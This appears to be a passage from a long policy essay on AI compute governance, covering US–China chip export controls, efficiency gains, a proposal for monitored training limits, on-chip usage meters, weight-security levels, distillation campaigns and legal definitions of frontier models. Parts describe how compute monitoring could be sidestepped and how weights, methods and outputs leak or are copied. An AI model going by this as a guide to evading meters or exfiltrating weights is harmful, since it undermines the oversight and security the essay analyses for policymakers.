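Epoch AI, which published the estimate, also reports that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about as much computing power as the largest American site had 27 months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, the site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, that will be less than 3% of the largest site's computing power.

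Horinger is only one of China's data centres, and Cottier and Bye think two others probably match or slightly exceed it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, citing a Bloomberg report with a single anonymous source, says the AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site fitted only with Chinese chips. That capacity is about six times the power Horinger uses now, but only part of the site is switched on.

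The gap in production is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. They consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030, because the controls limit both the number and quality of the chips it can make. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

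The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that such figures are a reason to keep the controls. It calculates that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

In an interview with Gordon (2026), in *'I told you so'*, Rakesh Kumar, a professor who has written a book on the chip industry, argues instead that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Huawei expects revenue of about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, 2026), while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Kumar's argument is compatible with Epoch AI's view of the size of the gap, because the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei but also limited what Huawei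 could sell them by restricting manufacturing equipment and memory.

### Why the models are closer than the data centres

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap was three to six months.

Efficiency alone is unlikely to explain how quickly Chinese models match American ones. Suppose a Chinese developer trains with a fourteenth of an American rival's compute, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. To match the American model six months later, the developer would need *g* = 14^2 = 196, more than three times the highest estimate of *g*. Matching it in three months would require *g* = 14^4, or about 38,000. Either Chinese developers had more computing power than the comparison of single sites suggests,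 or they avoided much of the work by copying.

There is evidence that China gets around the controls both by smuggling chips and by using chips abroad remotely. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, according to the Fortune commentary. The commentary also cites research from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from chips it uses remotely. The two estimates may not be shares of the same total, but they suggest that around half of China's computing power came through gaps in the controls. According to Parekh, Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, which played a vital part in training Kimi K3.

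Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if American companies stopped this completely.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that trained a good model with little compute. In its technical report of December 2024, the company put the final training run of V3, the model on which it later built R1, at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, experiments and earlier research. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success shows that good methods can make up for the H800's slower connections between chips, but not that a developer can do without Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem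 was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

Huawei's chips have so far replaced Nvidia's more easily for running models than for training them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia, while still using Huawei's to run models. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

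Software is part of the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Otherwise, they can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* checks the plausibility of this and other claims.

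Because the controls have leaked so much, the small gap between models is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. If the November rule works, 2027 will be a better test. But American companies began to police distillation more aggressively in September, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Even if chips stopped getting past the export controls, training a model of a given ability would keep getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two consequences: more developers can afford to train such a model (the access effect), and every developer can train a better model with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Large investors in compute can therefore still reach new abilities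 first, even while older abilities spread.

Suppose one developer has 10^26 FLOP for its next model and another has 10^25. Suppose also that a model gains ten points on some scale whenever its compute or efficiency increases tenfold, and that both developers learn of better methods at the same time.

| Efficiency of training methods | Score with 10^26 FLOP | Score with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 | 10 |
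| 10 times better | 30 | 20 |
| 100 times better | 40 | 30 |

The larger developer leads by ten points in every row of the table. If 20 points are enough to write a working cyberattack, only the larger developer can do it today. After a tenfold gain in efficiency the smaller one can too, but by then the larger one has reached 30 points, which no developer had before.

In months, however, the lead depends on how fast efficiency improves. If the larger developer has *R* times as much compute, the smaller one reaches the same score after

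*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Export controls work by increasing *R*. If they double it from 10 to 20, the delay grows by ln 2 / ln *g* years, or about seven and a half months at *g* = 3 but only two months at *g* = 60. The same shortage of chips therefore causes less delay when methods improve faster.

In reality, developers don't share their methods immediately. The larger developer's lead is longer than the formula implies if it keeps its best methods secret, and shorter if the smaller developer can learn from its outputs.

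### When more compute stops helping

The performance effect preserves a lead only while performance can still improve. If the scale in the example stopped at 30, both developers would reach the top after a hundredfold gain in efficiency. Some tasks have such a limit. A factory inspection system that already finds every faulty part can't find more, however large its owner's data centre. Nobody knows where the limit is for general ability, or whether developers will run short of useful data before reaching it.

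A lead also helps less when the danger starts at a fixed level of ability. If 20 points are enough to help design a biological weapon, the smaller developer's model is just as dangerous whether its rival has 30 points or 300. The rival's better model protects people only if somebody uses it to build defences in time. This can work for software, as the vetted release of Claude Mythos Preview showed. It is harder for pathogens, because a vaccine designed by a model must still be tested in trials and manufactured. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore advise governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities are widely available.

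Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies. That would matter for weapons research, the economy and AI research. Export controls are therefore better suited to rivalry between states, where the number of copies matters, than to preventing a catastrophe that one copy of a model could help to cause.

### The closing window

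Barnett looks at the same trend from the point of view of governments that might one day want to stop AI development altogether. Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let each other check compliance. People could keep using existing models.

The plan relies on the difference between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can find the large sites used for training, but they would have little chance of finding every small site that could run a model. Nor could a developer prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy. A government therefore has to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

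As training becomes more efficient, the legal limit has to fall, and eventually smaller, unmonitored groups of chips can train a dangerous model. Governments could extend monitoring to these groups, but each extension would be more costly and intrusive than the last. Methods for training one model across many separate sites would have a similar effect. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and control through computing power is no longer feasible.

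Barnett gives no date for this, but the efficiency gain it would require can be roughly estimated. A gaming card that sustained 10^14 FLOP per second would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. For it to do in that year what takes 10^26 FLOP today, methods would have to become about 32,000 times more efficient.

| Yearly gain *g* | Years until one card can do the work of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4 |
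| 10 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 2.5 |

These figures are extrapolations, and the lower ones are hard to believe. The training run would have to fit into the card's memory, and no one knows whether a 32,000-fold gain is possible. It is also unclear whether a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is catastrophically dangerous. But compute-based control would become very difficult well before a single card was enough, for instance once training needed only a hundred cards.

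A new kind of AI that needed far less compute could end this form of control more suddenly. Barnett calls that possibility speculative. Sutton and Javed plan to build a mind that runs on 20 watts, which would be an example if they succeed.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. They should track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and stop the spread of chip-making equipment. Barnett considers the burden of these measures relatively small today. Opponents could reply that the measures would give large cloud companies more power over everyone else, and that a government able to locate every chip could use that ability for other purposes. The plan also needs China's cooperation, which is less likely while the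 American and Chinese governments treat chips as a weapon against each other.

Export controls have a mixed effect on this plan. Barnett wants chip-making to stay concentrated because a few factories are easy to watch, and controls on manufacturing equipment help with that. But if Kumar is right, controls on finished chips give China a strong reason to build its own factories, which foreign inspectors could enter only with Beijing's consent.

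### Meters and trackers on the chips

Export controls provide no technical means of checking what happens to a chip after it leaves the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies three assumptions behind the controls: that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, that they can detect its diversion through another country, and that a buyer can't get the same computing power from the cloud or by combining weaker chips.

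Some monitoring is possible with today's equipment. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In one set of experiments, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model by analysing power use, network traffic and processor activity. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to fool it.

Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty between rivals would want a meter in the chip itself. The H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would need a new licence to continue once the allowance ran out. The blocks would have fewer than 40,000 transistors each and together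 take up about 0.5% of an H100.

No working prototype of the meters exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough chips, a total of five and a half to eight years. Even at *g* = 3, methods would by then be 420 to 6,600 times more efficient. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23. A hundred of today's data-centre chips could perform the larger amount in about ten weeks, so the meters would have to cover quite small groups of chips. All the older chips without meters would also still be in use.

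### Whether continual learning needs more chips

A system that keeps learning could make chip controls stronger or weaker, depending on how it learns. Processing a fragment of text takes 2 FLOP per weight, and learning from it takes another 6. A model that learns from a share *s* of the fragments it processes therefore needs an average of 2 + 6*s* FLOP per weight per fragment. It would need four times as much computation as a frozen model if it learned from every fragment, but only 3% more if it learned from the most useful 1%.

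Memory may be the tighter limit. In ordinary training, each weight takes up about 16 bytes, because the computer also stores the values it uses to calculate the next adjustment. A model that only answers needs two bytes per weight or fewer. A copy with 100 billion weights would therefore need about 1.6 terabytes while learning, compared with 200 gigabytes or less while only answering. If every customer had a full copy that learned separately, there would be enormous demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component Huawei is shortest of. Denying chips to China would then matter more than it does now.

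Adapters remove most of this demand. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights needs about 1.6 gigabytes for its own training data, although the chip must still hold the frozen model and calculate with it. Stored notes need hardly any extra memory and can shorten the work, as the transcripts did in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues. A developer might also train large new models less often if the old ones kept improving in use.

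Experience could also become scarce. A company short of chips can serve fewer customers, so it would also have fewer interactions to learn from. Chinese developers have many users despite the controls. According to Parekh, their models led the world in text processed through OpenRouter in 2026. But many of those models have open weights and run on other companies' servers, so much of the experience stays with the hosts unless they agree to share it.

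Continual learning would also complicate Barnett's plan, which lets people use existing models but restricts training. A model that updates its weights as it works is being used and trained at the same time. Inspectors would have to forbid or limit lasting changes to the weights. A system that learned by storing notes could satisfy either rule, because a meter on the chip would record its learning as ordinary inference.

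## Protecting model weights from theft

Chip controls can slow a rival only if it has to train its own model. Someone who steals a trained model needs neither the chips nor the money used to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours.

A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. Fable 5 has more classifiers around it, but anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5.

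### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. It also defines the security scale the industry usually uses, which has five levels based on the strongest attacker a company could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
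|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

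Many of the defences depend on the weights being one large file in a known place. Anthropic lists ten controls, including a cap on how much data can leave its network. If the cap were one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out, and staff would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights. These controls fail if copies exist elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

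### Promises, duties and the level reached

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to adopt a higher security standard once a model reached certain capability thresholds, and to pause development if it couldn't. Version 3, released in February 2026, is looser. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company now names RAND's security level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's announcement of version 3 cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies.

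Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also uses the RAND scale. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could automate AI research.

No law requires developers to meet a particular RAND security level. The European AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and under the Code of Practice each developer states which attackers its defences should stop. The Code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

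The European and Californian rules differ more on what happens after a theft. A developer that has signed the Code must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft only if it results in death or injury, so the state might not hear of it until someone has used the stolen model to hurt people.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, but Anthropic's own August report is not much more favorable. In it, the company says its protections are aimed at criminals, activists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop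 sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, thinks companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to improve their security. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require companies to do more, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal for a national effort to reach level 5.

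### Four targets

A rival that wants to match a model doesn't necessarily need its weights.

| Target | Size | Who holds it | How it leaks | Does guarding the weights protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 2 terabytes for a trillion weights | The developer and the cloud companies it uses | Break-ins, disloyal staff | Yes |
| Training method | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Researchers and engineers | Conversation, job changes, published papers | Hardly |
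| Outputs | About 200 megabytes for 10,000 long transcripts | Every customer | Ordinary use, resale | No |
| Gathered experience | From a page of notes to 200 terabytes of adapters | The developer, hosting companies or users | Stolen logs and devices, resale of conversations | Only what training has put into the weights |

### Distillation as a way around the vault

A developer can't keep a model's outputs secret, because it sells them. In its risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts that make another model measurably better at coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript has 5,000 fragments of text at four bytes each, the collection takes up 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the two-terabyte weight file.

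The known campaigns were far larger. According to Lawfare, in February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

The US government has taken up the complaint. A White House memo in April accused mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies say the Chinese government is likely aware of the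 copying but give no direct evidence that it directs it.

Exchange counts measure effort, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying that its competitors copy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 and R1 and cannot have contributed to them. The DeepSeek researchers' own estimate, that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months without distillation, is a better indication of how much distillation helps.

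Restricting who can use a model protects its outputs better than guarding the weight files does. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. But access restrictions can fail too. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies got hold of a key that gave access to several Claude models, though not to their weights. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks.

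For models on general sale, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. When Anthropic trained other models on these summarised transcripts, the gains in coding and hacking clearly shrank, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust". The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld warns that honest heavy users could then wonder whether their answers are worse too.

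One company's defences can also lead an attacker to target another company. Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, it gave up because of the safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Z.ai employees thought were less well protected. Anthropic expects stealing weights to similarly become more attractive by comparison as distillation and anonymous access become harder.

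### If ability comes mainly from the method

RAND has extended its scale to training methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways methods can leak, based on the literature and the judgment of 20 experts. The experts rated human weaknesses, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level. The cap on outgoing data does not protect methods, because ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes and would pass a limit of one megabyte per second in 0.03 seconds. An employee may also remember what the pages say.

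A thief can use stolen weights the same day. A method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it then improves every model they train until something better replaces it. Its value can be estimated with the yearly efficiency gain *g*. If a company's methods are *τ* years ahead, a rival that obtains all of them gains as much as if its computing power had grown by a factor of

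*g*^*τ*.

At *g* = 3, a year's worth of methods is equivalent to three times as many chips. A developer using the whole of Huawei's Horinger site would in effect go from 81,000 H100s to 243,000 without importing any. At *g* = 60, even six months' worth would be equivalent to nearly eight times as many chips. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so methods may already be a more valuable secret than the thresholds imply.

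Methods spread quickly when rivals can see that something works. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had been trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. They estimate that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Edwin Mansfield's survey *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) found that the details of a new product or process generally reached competitors within about a year.

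The short lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is weaker evidence of copied secrets than it seems, because distillation and independent discovery also shorten it. Companies also rarely disclose which secrets they have lost.

Job changes are a particular problem in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. State law voids nearly all contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take documents or disclose secrets, but researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed.

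Stronger protection for methods therefore means restricting staff more tightly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels for methods, which correspond to those for weights. At the second level, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments, screening of new employees and a ban on using personal devices for research. At the fourth, employees must report relationships and follow strict travel rules. The fifth requires security clearances, forbids remote work and includes living quarters on site.

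The experts disagreed about whether the upper security levels would be worth the disruption, especially since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. For example, if a company has a four-month lead and its security measures slow research by a fifth, a competitor working at the company's original speed will catch up in 20 months without stealing anything. Secrecy at that level would also make it harder for outside evaluators to find out what a company was doing, and finding that out is the main purpose of laws such as SB 53.

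Secret methods can also leak through AI systems, since a company that trains its coding assistant on internal research may teach the assistant those methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling such training data from the second level upward and, at the fourth, excluding coding assistants that run on outside servers. An assistant that kept learning from researchers would make both precautions harder to follow, because their research would be its training data.

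### If ability comes mainly from experience

A stolen copy of a system that keeps learning does not receive what the original learns after the theft. At Cursor's fastest pace, a stolen copy of Composer would be 144 versions out of date after 30 days. Each version changes little, so the loss would be smaller than it sounds.

A thief may also miss whatever the system has stored outside its weights. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, stealing only the original file would have given a thief a little over half of the full system's performance, and taking the transcripts as well would have given nearly all of it. But the transcripts were useful for the tasks in that experiment, and might be of little use to a thief with other plans.

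If a company keeps a separate adapter for each of a million customers, a cap of one megabyte per second on data transfers would force a thief to spend more than six years taking them all, but any one customer's adapter could still be stolen in 200 seconds. Requiring approval by two people also doesn't work when software has to rewrite a million files every night, and an attacker who took over that software would have the same access.

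Storage on users' own machines leaves no central collection to steal. Each theft exposes one person or company, but few households and small businesses can defend themselves against the criminal syndicates of level 3.

The information a learning system gathers is also more sensitive than an ordinary model, because it comes from private work. Such material already circulates without anyone having to steal a model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude to produce training data. Some contained names, email addresses and company data, and the affected sessions were in at least a dozen languages. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' exchanges with Claude.

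Safety monitoring adds to what a thief could steal. Anthropic is moving toward keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, because some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. That data would include a month of customers' work.

### Whether changed weights are worth stealing

Weights may well remain the main target for thieves even if AI systems learn continuously. If a company uses its customers' experience to update one central model, the latest weights contain what the model has learned from all of them, so a thief doesn't need the logs, the feedback or the training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

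Model weights can also reveal private data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorized passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 only by querying it. Some contained names and contact details. Someone with the weights could query the model indefinitely, with no company to notice or block them.

The age of a stolen copy matters much more to a competitor than to an attacker. A copy that can plan a cyberattack on the day of the theft can still plan one a month later, although defenders may by then have fixed some of the flaws it would exploit. The thief could also let the copy keep learning from its new users.

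A stolen model loses value once attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model. As Ord points out, weights are also worth less to someone who can't afford much inference. Guarding a released model's weights may therefore delay attackers by only months, while building defences against states can take years. The case for strong security is better for models that a company keeps internal, since rivals can't distil them and the lag between open-weight models and the best public ones doesn't show how far ahead they are.

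When a system learns outside the central model, the wording of each duty determines which parts of the system it covers. California's requirement concerns "model weights", which arguably include a customer's adapter, because it consists of weights, but not a file of notes that teaches the system the same thing.

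## Defining the regulated model in law

A duty can cover a system's weights or notes only if the law covers the system. A legislature can define which systems it covers by naming a technology, such as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or an effect, such as the ability to help somebody build a weapon. It is easy to tell whether a system uses a named technology, but engineers may stop using that technology. A definition based on an effect stays relevant for longer, though people can disagree about whether a given system has that effect.

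### Technology neutrality and its critics

Lawyers discuss this choice as a question of technology neutrality. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), showed that people use the phrase for several aims. Some want the law to regulate what people do rather than the tools they use. Others want it to avoid favouring one product over its rivals, or want a statute that won't need amending every few years. Koops thought neutrality a good starting point but warned that wording abstract enough to last can leave people unsure what the law requires.

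Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes laws that apply in the same way whatever the technology from laws that single out one technology but don't favour any particular way of building it. Reed's term for the second is "implementation neutrality". California's SB 53 contains a small example of it, since the law applies only to one class of AI model but counts integer and floating-point operations alike.

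The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 shows how a law can go wrong when technology changes. It required police to get a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but let them get older messages with a subpoena or a court order that was easier to obtain. In 1986 storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, so a message left on the provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. Once people kept years of mail online, the rule let police read most of their correspondence without a warrant. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant anyway, and in 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to change the rule, but the Senate never passed the change.

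The 180 days were a proxy for whether the owner still cared about the message, and they stopped being a reliable one. A compute threshold can fail in the same way. By contrast, the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers "video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials", and the broader second category allowed a court to apply it to the streaming service Hulu in 2012.

Paul Ohm argued for laws that name specific technologies in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). If a law gives the police a power in neutral terms, the power extends to every later invention without anyone debating it. A law about a particular technology loses its effect as the technology disappears, and legislators then have to decide again. Ohm was writing about laws that empower the state. His argument is weaker for laws that restrain companies, since an outdated restraint leaves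 the public unprotected until the legislature acts. But it still has some force for a broad AI law, which also gives officials power over future inventions.

Laws that define AI by its use can also become outdated. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose. ChatGPT appeared the following year and had no particular purpose, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

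### Three definitions

California's SB 53 defines an AI model very broadly. The law firm Davis Polk traces the definition to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is also "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to models that meet this narrower definition. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), New York adopted the wording in March 2026 amendments, and Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House use a matching definition.

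Under Article 3(63) of the European AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify the form of the output.

A developer can't easily tell from this whether its model is general enough. The Commission therefore added a working test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. A 10^23 FLOP run costs about $140,000 at the chip speed and price assumed earlier for a 10^25 run. The Commission focused on language because, it said, people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason,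 so a model that produces it can usually do more kinds of task than any other.

The test is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes it but isn't general-purpose, because it only transcribes speech. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it meets the Act's definition.

### Four imagined systems

None of the following systems exists, but each takes one of the changes discussed so far to an extreme.

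- A small efficient learner uses a new architecture. Its developer trained it on broad data with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and it writes and codes as well as the best models of 2026.
- A robot controller took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on video and recorded movements. It can cook, assemble furniture and lift patients, but its only output is commands to motors.
- A collection of 2,000 specialist models, each trained on one subject with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, works behind a program that sends each question to the right specialist. Together they took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.
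- An apprentice took 10^22 FLOP to train. It can talk but knows little when it goes on sale, and it learns its owner's trade over several months by changing its weights on the owner's machine.

| System | Foundation model under SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | General-purpose under Article 3(63) | Passes the Commission's working test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small efficient learner | Yes | No, by a factor of 2,000 | Yes | No, too little compute |
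| Robot controller | Arguable | Yes | Probably | No, wrong kind of output |
| 2,000 specialists | Arguable as a whole | Only if added together | Probably not | No, unless added together |
| Apprentice | Probably | No | Doubtful | No, too little compute |

All four could be important products, but the Commission's working test covers none of them unless someone adds the specialists together. The test was meant to describe the language and image models of 2025, and it does that quite well.

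The efficient learner is the easiest case for Europe to fix. It clearly meets the wording of the Act, so the Commission could treat it as an exception to the working test and then designate it as a model with systemic risk. California has no similar way to bring it under its rules.

Whether California's law covers the robot controller depends on "generality of output". Its developer could argue that motor commands are a single, narrow kind of output, while the state could reply that they add up to almost any physical action. The European definition requires a model to be able to perform a wide range of tasks, and the controller seems to meet it. If the developer persuaded a court otherwise, the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the controller would no longer matter, because the 10^25 threshold and the power to designate both apply only to general-purpose models. The Act's rules for high-risk products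 might still cover the finished robot.

A router with 2,000 specialists raises the question of what counts as one model. Current language models often contain many "experts", but developers train them together and store them as one set of weights, so nobody doubts that they form a single model. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, finds it unclear how compute thresholds would treat several models that answer jointly, or a new model made by merging parts of old ones. California's law may handle this better, perhaps by accident, because it defines an AI "model" as a machine-based *system*, and a router with its specialists fits that description. The European Act treats models as components of systems, which makes it harder to call the whole collection a model.

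The apprentice is the hardest system to fit into these definitions. SB 53 refers to what a model is *adaptable* to, which suits a system whose main ability is to learn. But the only further training that counts toward the statute's 10^26 threshold is training that "the developer" applies, so an owner's lessons would not count. Article 3(63) concerns what a model can competently do, and on the day of sale the apprentice can do very little. Six months later, one copy can competently keep books and another can do electrical work, but neither performs a wide range of tasks. Perhaps no single copy would ever be general-purpose, although the product can learn nearly any job. An annex to the Act lists the ability to learn new, distinct tasks among the grounds for designation, but only for a model that already counts as general-purpose.

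Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify other ways a developer can reuse earlier work to keep a new model's official training total low. For example, the developer can use an existing model to guide a new one's early training, or enlarge a model that somebody has already trained. They group the gaps under fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and inference.

Naming each new technique as it appears is a poor way to define the regulated model. CSIS points out that New York's abandoned clause on distillation would not have covered an equally capable small model produced by another method.

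### Keeping a definition current

The EU can update some of its rules faster than others. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines, including the 10^23 test, on its own, although only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. It can also designate a single model below 10^25 FLOP based on the model's abilities or reach, using criteria such as benchmark results, access to tools and the number of business users. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a candidate. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also change the threshold, for instance because algorithms have become more efficient. The Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Only a change to Article 3(63) needs a new law.

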